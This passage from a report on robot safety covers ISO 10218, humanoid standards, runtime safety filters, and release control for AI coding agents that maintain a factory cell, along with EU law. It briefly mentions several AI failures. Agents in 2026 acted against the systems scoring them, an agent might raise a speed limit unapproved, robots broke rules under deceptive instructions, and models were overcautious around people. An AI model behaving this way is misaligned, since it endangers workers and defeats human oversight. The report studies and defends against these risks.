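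Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms that weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, and Class II covers all other robots. Safety functions need only meet PL b in Class I but generally need to meet PL d in Class II. Manufacturers must also make sure the arm holds a safe position when the power fails, and assess whether an intruder on the network could create a safety risk.

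The most important change for the integrator is that Part 2 covers the whole application, including the parts, the task program and the other machines. The risk assessment must cover 22 kinds of task over the life of the cell, from commissioning to disposal, up from ten in 2011. Software must protect safety settings against unauthorised changes and use a checksum, a number calculated from the settings, to show that they are still the approved ones. In a kitting cell with coding agents, the checksum would reveal the change if an agent raised a speed limit to save time.

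Part 2 also covers robots that may touch people. The integrator has to measure the force and pressure of possible contacts, and an annex gives limits for 29 regions of the body. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be suitable for working beside people. Even a light arm can injure someone if it is holding a sharp piece of metal.

### When the task, the tool or the floor changes

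These requirements assume that the integrator knows what the robot will do, which is less certain when a foreman can ask for anything in ordinary language. If a coding agent writes a new task program for each request, the integrator can't assess each one in advance, even though the program is part of the application. A practical solution is to assess a range of work, defined by the permitted parts, grippers, zones, speeds and forces. Requests within that range, such as "put the screws in first", then need no new assessment, unlike requests outside it, such as "clean the conveyor with solvent".

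The integrator also needs to know the tools and parts, because pressure depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. A force of 30 newtons produces a pressure of 3 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding. The same force produces 150 newtons per square centimetre when applied through 0.2 square centimetres of a pipe's rim. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar tool can therefore become dangerous even if its speed and force stay the same. The risk assessment for the kitting cell should be based on the sharpest part the robot is allowed to pick up.

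An arm bolted to the floor can be made safe by cutting its power, because its brakes hold it still. A two-legged robot would fall over without power, so to stop safely it has to keep balancing or lower itself to the ground under control. This requires its motors and balancing software to keep working during the stop. A robot 1.7 metres tall could also fall on somebody standing that far away, so its height would have to be added to the separation distance.

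Neither part of ISO 10218 covers the risks of a robot moving around. According to the proposal for a new standard submitted to ISO, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and another robot standard, ISO 13482, doesn't apply in industry. ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill this gap for robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. It covers only the robot, and a second part will cover integration. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control, so it would not apply to a humanoid that someone steers remotely to record demonstrations.

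A company that wants to use a humanoid before these humanoid standards are ready still has to assess the risks. Until then, the simplest measure is a fence far enough from the robot that it can't fall on anyone.

### Filtering movements while the robot works

Stopping a robot can prevent an accident, but frequent stops can make the robot useless. A runtime check between the policy and the motors can correct dangerous movements earlier. It passes on each command, changes it or replaces it with braking. Because it checks the movement itself, it works for both code and VLAs. Checking a program's text before it runs, for example to reject forbidden commands, can't account for where a person will be standing when the arm moves.

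Parma and colleagues developed a filter based on a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the system is safe. Theirs is

h = d_min − C

where d_min is the smallest distance between person and robot that would occur if the robot braked now. The filter calculates it from their current distance and speeds and the person's acceleration, 500 times a second. It then allows only commands for which

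dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

so the safety margin h may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. With the value of γ in the experiments, 9.65, the margin may shrink by up to 97 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres, but by less than 10 centimetres a second when it is 1 centimetre. At zero it may not shrink at all. If h starts positive and the robot always has a command that satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative, so the person and the robot never come closer than C. This holds for any policy, including one that tries to drive the arm straight at the person.

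The guarantee holds only if the sensors locate the person correctly, the arm brakes as the model predicts, and, while the arm is stopping, the person's acceleration stays close enough to constant for the margin C to cover the difference. If a sensor is late or somebody suddenly steps in, there may be no command that satisfies the inequality. The filter then brakes as hard as the motors allow, which is the best remaining option, but the guarantee no longer holds. The software also ran on an ordinary Linux computer, and using the right formula doesn't make it a PL d safety function, so a factory would still need a certified stop underneath it.

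The new filter increases output. In a simulation of just over four hours, with recorded movements of a person near the robot, the arm completed 41 laps under the standard rule, which slowed it to an average of 15 percent of its planned speed. With a simple version of the new filter, it completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path to avoid the person, which could drive it into a fence or container. Another version, which slows the arm and limits how far it may deviate, reduced the average deviation by 63 percent in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e arm.

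Google DeepMind reports a related improvement for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which checks the robot's reasoning during a task to avoid hazards. According to Infobae, the rate of safe completion rose by 33 percent with obstacles nearby and by 43 percent with people nearby, but nobody outside the company has verified these figures. A 43 percent rise is possible only if the starting rate was at most 70 percent, so before the improvement the robot failed to finish at least three in ten of the tasks near people, or finished them unsafely. The improvement is considerable for a research model, but the model is still far less reliable than a safety function.

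### Recognising a dangerous task

Distance and speed limits concern how a robot moves. Whether it should do the task at all is a question of what researchers call semantic safety, because the answer depends on what the objects and instructions mean. For example, putting a can on a hot hob can be dangerous, even though it can require almost the same movement as putting it on a shelf.

Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic as a test of this judgment in a model that directs other components. Among other things, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls. In the kitting cell, the model might have to refuse to reach into a container while a worker's hand is in it. Hansen and Xu say the benchmark also covers enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the surroundings. A model needs to do both because a task that was safe when it started can become dangerous halfway through.

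The Embodied Safety Exam is one of the new groups of tasks in Wang and colleagues' Embodied First Exam. It mixes hazardous requests with harmless ones, since an agent that refused everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on hazardous requests. The team breaks down each task and attaches the safety rules as conditions on the ordinary steps, so the agent has to work safely as well as decide whether to start.

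*LEASH* (2026) found that some models become overly cautious in robot settings when people are present. If a kitting robot stopped whenever a worker walked past, somebody would soon be tempted to switch the check off. But the same work found that too little caution was a much more serious problem. On RoboRisk, a benchmark of hazards in open-ended robot tasks, six models had harm rates from 9 to 77 percent. These rates come from scenes meant to expose such hazards and would be lower in ordinary work, but even the best model was wrong too often to be the only safeguard.

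Robots seem to take more risks when their camera images are poor. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that in tests by Robocurve, robots exceeded the accepted level of risk 27 percent of the time, for example by placing a can of flammable material on a hob. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88 percent. This may be relevant to factories, where dirty lenses are common, but the report is second-hand and doesn't explain how Robocurve set the threshold. Developers also test whether deceptively worded instructions can get a robot to break its safety rules, and no model they have reported on resists every attempt.

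Adding more checks helps only if they fail in different situations. Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. *LEASH* proposes a safety layer with three gates that can be added to almost any robot system. The planner and all three gates share one set of safety rules. This keeps their decisions consistent, but if the rules omit a hazard, the planner and the gates will all miss it.

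### Are certified limits enough?

There is a good case for relying on certified limits alone, because a robot injures people by hitting them, crushing them or dropping something on them, and all of these depend on position, speed and force. If the safety functions control those, the reason for a bad movement doesn't matter, and a model's judgment only adds another unreliable component. This argument is nearly right for the kitting cell, where the arm can reach supports, pipes, screws and a tray. The worst it can do within its limits is damage parts or send an incorrect kit to the assembly line.

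Limits on speed, force and position do not guarantee safety when the harm depends on what the robot is handling. A robot cleaning up a spill could mix two cleaning agents and release a toxic gas while moving slowly and gently inside its permitted zone. A robot with a force limit of 30 newtons could crack a circuit board by pushing on it with 20.

Even the kitting robot could defeat a process interlock. The PLC keeps the conveyor's gate open until a sensor beyond it detects the tray. If the robot laid a support in front of that sensor while trying to clear a jam, the PLC would close the gate on the next tray as soon as it left the first sensor. Speed, force and zone limits would not prevent this if the sensor was within the arm's reach. Integrators already have to consider that people may bypass safeguards to save time, and should now also consider that robots may.

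Engineers can guard against many of these hazards physically, by covering the sensor, locking up the cleaning agents, or moving the valve out of reach. None of these measures requires the robot to understand the danger. How well this works depends on how many of the hazards engineers can list in advance. A careful team can list nearly all of them for a cell that handles six kinds of part. But the list will be incomplete for a humanoid that has to tidy whatever it finds in a workshop, so that robot also needs a model that can recognise dangers nobody listed.

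That model should be able to refuse a task or request a stop, but never to cancel a stop or raise a limit. If it is wrong, the robot either loses time or does something that the physical limits already allow. Until the harm rates are much lower, dangerous chemicals should be kept in a locked cupboard that the robot can't open.

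## Approving changes and assigning responsibility

The acceptance test and the risk assessment describe the kitting cell as it was when they were done. If coding agents keep improving how it inserts pipes, the cell could be running different software a week later. The manufacturer has to decide which changes may reach the production line, and someone has to be responsible for the consequences.

### Who makes each decision

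A company can hand over some of the following decisions to a machine and keep the others:

| Decision | Conventional cell | Cell run by a VLA | Cell maintained by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Production planner | Planner or foreman | Planner or foreman |
| Planning the steps | Programmer, in advance | Reasoning model, during the work | Agent, in the program it writes |
| Choosing the movements | Programmer, as waypoints | VLA | Program, VLA or both |
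| Writing control code | Programmer | Programmer | Agent |
| Changing the training method | No training | Developer's engineers | Agent |
| Accepting a new version | Engineer who tests it | Engineer who tests it | Agent, using checks that people froze |
| Releasing it to production | Person in charge of the cell | Person in charge, or the supplier of an online model | A named person or, if nobody sets a rule, the agent |

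A robot's freedom to determine its own movements doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to approve. A VLA generates every movement itself, but a thorough test of it stays valid as long as the weights, cameras and parts stay the same. If an agent rewrites a waypoint program every night, last week's test no longer applies, even though the program only moves the robot through fixed positions.

The supplier of an online model can also release a new version without asking anyone at the plant. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and partners in six countries. The document advises operators of operational technology, meaning equipment such as PLCs that controls physical processes, to ask whether a product works without a constant connection to the vendor and to keep the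 ability to switch off its AI features. The contract for the kitting cell should also let the plant decide when to switch to a new model version.

### How engineers approve control software

A typical change to a PLC program starts with a written request describing the change and the reason for it. An engineer edits a copy of the program and tests it in a simulator or on spare hardware. A colleague compares the old and new versions line by line, and the person in charge of the cell signs off on the change. The team then loads the program while production is stopped, tests the affected functions, and keeps the old version in case something goes wrong.

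This works because changes are rare and small, and because the engineer who wrote them can explain them.

### A dozen proposals a day

Reviewers would soon fall behind an agent. Koziolek and colleagues estimated 42.8 minutes for reviewing one control diagram. If each change to the kitting cell took as long to review, a dozen would take 8.6 hours, more than one reviewer's working day.

Careful reviewers also miss mistakes. In the benchmark audit that Tu and colleagues describe, at least ten of the tasks that the team eventually revised had passed three rounds of checking by PLC engineers. Those engineers were looking for mistakes, whereas someone who has just approved 200 harmless changes in a row has less reason to expect one.

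Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety-related information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. It doesn't measure how often either happens.

A second model could check the changes first, but if few changes are harmful, most of its warnings may be false. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and the model flags 90 percent of the harmful ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, and miss two harmful changes. Because only about one warning in six is correct, reviewers will get used to dismissing them.

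Testing is slow too. SemaPLC voids every earlier check after an edit, and repeating those checks takes little time in software. On the kitting cell, repeating the 300-tray test takes five hours, so a plant running two shifts a day has time for one test a night. The team could test twelve changes together, but if one makes the test fail, finding it by testing half of the remaining changes at a time can take four more nights.

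The 300-tray test can also miss a series of small losses. If ten releases each lower the robot's success rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate falls from 99.5 to 98.5 percent, even though each release is more likely to pass the test than to fail it.

Finally, nobody may know why a change works. Xiao and colleagues describe how agents in ENPIRE copied and merged one another's training recipes without human intervention. After a few merges, an engineer may find a dozen altered settings and no single author who can explain them. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial equipment.

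A prediction can partly replace an explanation. The agent could state in advance that tilting the pipe by 3 degrees will reduce jams at the rim and leave the insertion force unchanged. If jams stay the same but the success rate rises, something else has changed, and the team should find out what before accepting the agent's change. The team should check the prediction with measurements independent of the agent, because agents under test in 2026 sometimes acted against the systems that scored them.

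### A release procedure for the kitting cell

Suppose the agents work on a separate practice station and the plant releases at most one version a week (the numbers are illustrative):

1. Keep the verifier, the test parts' measurements, the safety settings and the release software on computers where the agents have no write access.
2. Have the agent submit each change with a reason and a prediction. Reject the change if the prediction fails.
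3. Combine the accepted changes into one numbered version that contains the programs, model weights, prompts, camera settings and PLC code. Record which agent and which people worked on it.
4. Calculate a checksum of the package, and refuse to load any package with a different one. SemaPLC does this for PLC code, where the delivered file must match the last one that compiled.
5. Test the version in simulation, then on the practice station, and then on the real cell, with the 300-tray test at night or, if the weights have changed, the full acceptance test.
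6. Have a process engineer approve the results and a safety engineer confirm that the version stays within the range of work in the risk assessment. Both sign by name.
7. Load the version at the start of a shift with a technician present. Go back to the old version after seven failures in one shift.
8. Repeat the full acceptance test every three months, even if every weekly test has passed.

At 480 trays per shift, the seven-failure rule would catch a fall in the success rate from 99.5 to 98 percent within the first shift about 85 percent of the time. If the robot is still at 99.5 percent, the rule would trigger needlessly in about one shift in 90. Any worker at the cell should be able to order a return to the old version, but only the two approvers can release a new one.

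The plant can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a known fault into a proposal and removing it before anything reaches the robot. If a reviewer finds all of ten planted faults, the plant can be 95 percent confident that the reviewer detects at least 74 percent of such faults. A reviewer who misses several probably has too much to review.

| Safeguard | What it costs | What it misses |
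|---|---|---|
| Checks the agent can't edit | A separate computer, and an engineer's time for each new part | Mistakes in the checks themselves |
| Version record and checksum | Little, once the software exists | Changes outside the software, such as a worn gripper |
| Prediction for each change | Some useful changes rejected or delayed | A correct prediction with an unmentioned side effect |
| Staged tests | At least one night per release | Rare faults and small losses |
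| Return to the old version | A needless return every 90 shifts or so | The bad trays before it, and any damage |
| Named approvers | Perhaps an hour or two a week | Whatever they don't understand or don't expect |
| Planted faults | Part of the reviewers' time | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |

Under the weekly limit, a good change found on Monday may have to wait until the following week. This delay matters little for a cell that already meets its target. If the cell is failing badly, the plant should stop it or go back to an older version rather than rush out a new change, because a hurried release is most likely to go wrong when everyone wants it.

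An agent may adjust a grip angle or a retry limit and leave the approvers to judge it as part of the weekly package. Some changes need a person's separate decision every time:

- limits on speed, force and space, and anything connected to a guard or an emergency stop;
- the verifier, its thresholds and the parts set aside for the final test;
- the parts, tools and zones the robot may use;
- interlocks and signals between the robot, the PLC and other machines;
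- the agent's own permissions and network connections;
- a change to a different base model;
- the release procedure itself.

Several of these changes seldom affect the success rate, so a test of 300 trays would not reveal that an agent had made them.

### What the security agencies advise

CISA and its partners say AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. They advise caution with AI that controls equipment directly, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend that a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the machine's state trigger mandatory human intervention. In the kitting cell, for example, new timing for the conveyor gate could take effect only after the belt has stopped and a technician has confirmed it.

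The guidance also recommends setting a performance level below which the plant goes back to a system without AI. For the kitting cell, that might be a person filling trays by hand, which works only if someone keeps in practice. Staff should be able to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses, and the logs should record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

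This is voluntary advice for operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power companies. Most factories are free to ignore it, but it is sensible for any plant with a PLC. It recommends human approval and warns about overreliance, but a busy approver can approve changes and still rely too heavily on the AI. Limiting the number of changes is therefore as important as having someone approve them.

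In May 2026, CISA (2026) announced further joint guidance on AI agents in general, which lists unclear accountability among the risks. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies warn against giving agents broad access and advise starting with low-risk tasks. The newsletter TinyFish quotes the recommendation to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Weekly releases that can be rolled back quickly fit this advice better than continuous updates.

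### European law in December 2026

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force and takes machinery out of most of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The Machinery Regulation will cover new cells from January. Machinery placed on the market before then stays under the old directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

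The regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, describes one category as safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". This would clearly include a camera system that stops the arm when it recognises a person and keeps learning in service. The VLA that fills the trays would not fall into this category, provided that separate certified functions protect people.

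A network that engineers train once and then freeze is harder to classify. The regulation's explanatory recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. A manufacturer that wants to use one in a safety function should consult an assessment body before building the cell around it.

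Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead write the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation. Until the Commission does so, the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation for occupational risks, says manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, though the real effect depends on what the Commission writes.

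The Omnibus also redefined "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a machine counts as high-risk. The term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. According to a recital, AI intended only for automation or better performance has no safety function. The kitting robot's VLA seems to fall outside the first category, but it could fall under the second if its failure could injure someone. Certified limits that stop the arm whatever the VLA does would therefore help with the VLA's legal classification as well as with safety. This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it.

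### When a change makes the factory the manufacturer

Under EU law, the manufacturer carries out the risk assessment, prepares the technical documents and declares that the machine complies. For a kitting cell, the manufacturer is usually the integrator. A carmaker that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer from the start.

A later change can shift this responsibility. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *New rules for machinery products* (2023) that whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The supplier item describes this as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new safety risk or increases an existing one. The regulation attaches further conditions, so a company should check borderline cases against the legal text.

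If an agent changes the angle at which the arm grips pipes, the risk to people would normally stay the same. Raising the arm's speed from 1 to 2 metres a second would almost double the distance at which it has to start braking for a person. If the integrator never planned for that speed, the change is very likely to be substantial.

Under the recitals, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also cover expected software updates and behaviour intended to evolve. An integrator can therefore describe in advance what the agents may change and within what limits. The range of work in the risk assessment is legally useful because changes within it are foreseen. A vague statement such as "the software may improve over time" would give the integrator nothing specific to assess. After a substantial modification, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on machines in the assembly that the change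 doesn't affect, so new robot software doesn't necessarily require new documents for the whole conveyor.

### The United States and China

The United States has no federal approval procedure for industrial robots comparable to the EU's. Employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and the industry has a national version of ISO 10218, on which China has also based national robot safety standards. In all three places, the integrator's risk assessment is the natural starting point for deciding whether a change needs new approval.

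### Who answers for a changed robot

Developers and standards bodies leave much of the responsibility with whoever builds the cell. Google DeepMind excludes safety-critical uses, and ISO 10218 assigns many duties to the builder. CISA says that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and advises operators to agree on roles beforehand with the AI developer, the equipment supplier and the integrator.

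For the kitting cell, the EU rules probably lead to these answers:

| What has changed | Who answers for the cell's compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The integrator |
| The integrator installs an update that its risk assessment covers | The integrator |
| The plant's agent changes a grip angle within the assessed range | The integrator for the design, the plant for staying within the range |
| The plant's agent raises a speed limit that the integrator had fixed | The plant, as the new manufacturer |
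| An online model changes without notice | Disputed, unless the contract settles it |

An agent can't sign a declaration of conformity, so the company that lets it change the cell would presumably answer for the change as if an employee had made it. A manufacturer might forbid all changes to keep responsibility simple, but it would give up the improvements the agents were supposed to deliver. An integrator that allows changes without limit would accept responsibility for a cell it has never seen. The most workable arrangement is for the integrator to approve a narrow range of changes and for the plant to pay for a new assessment whenever it wants to go beyond that range. Many integrators will need help with this, since about 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Council of the EU.

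Compensation for an injury is a separate question from compliance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In a dispute over either, investigators will want to know which version was running, what had changed since the last assessment and who approved it. A plant with the signed record and the matching package can answer the same day. If its agents changed the cell directly, the plant may not be able to reconstruct what the robot was running when the accident happened.
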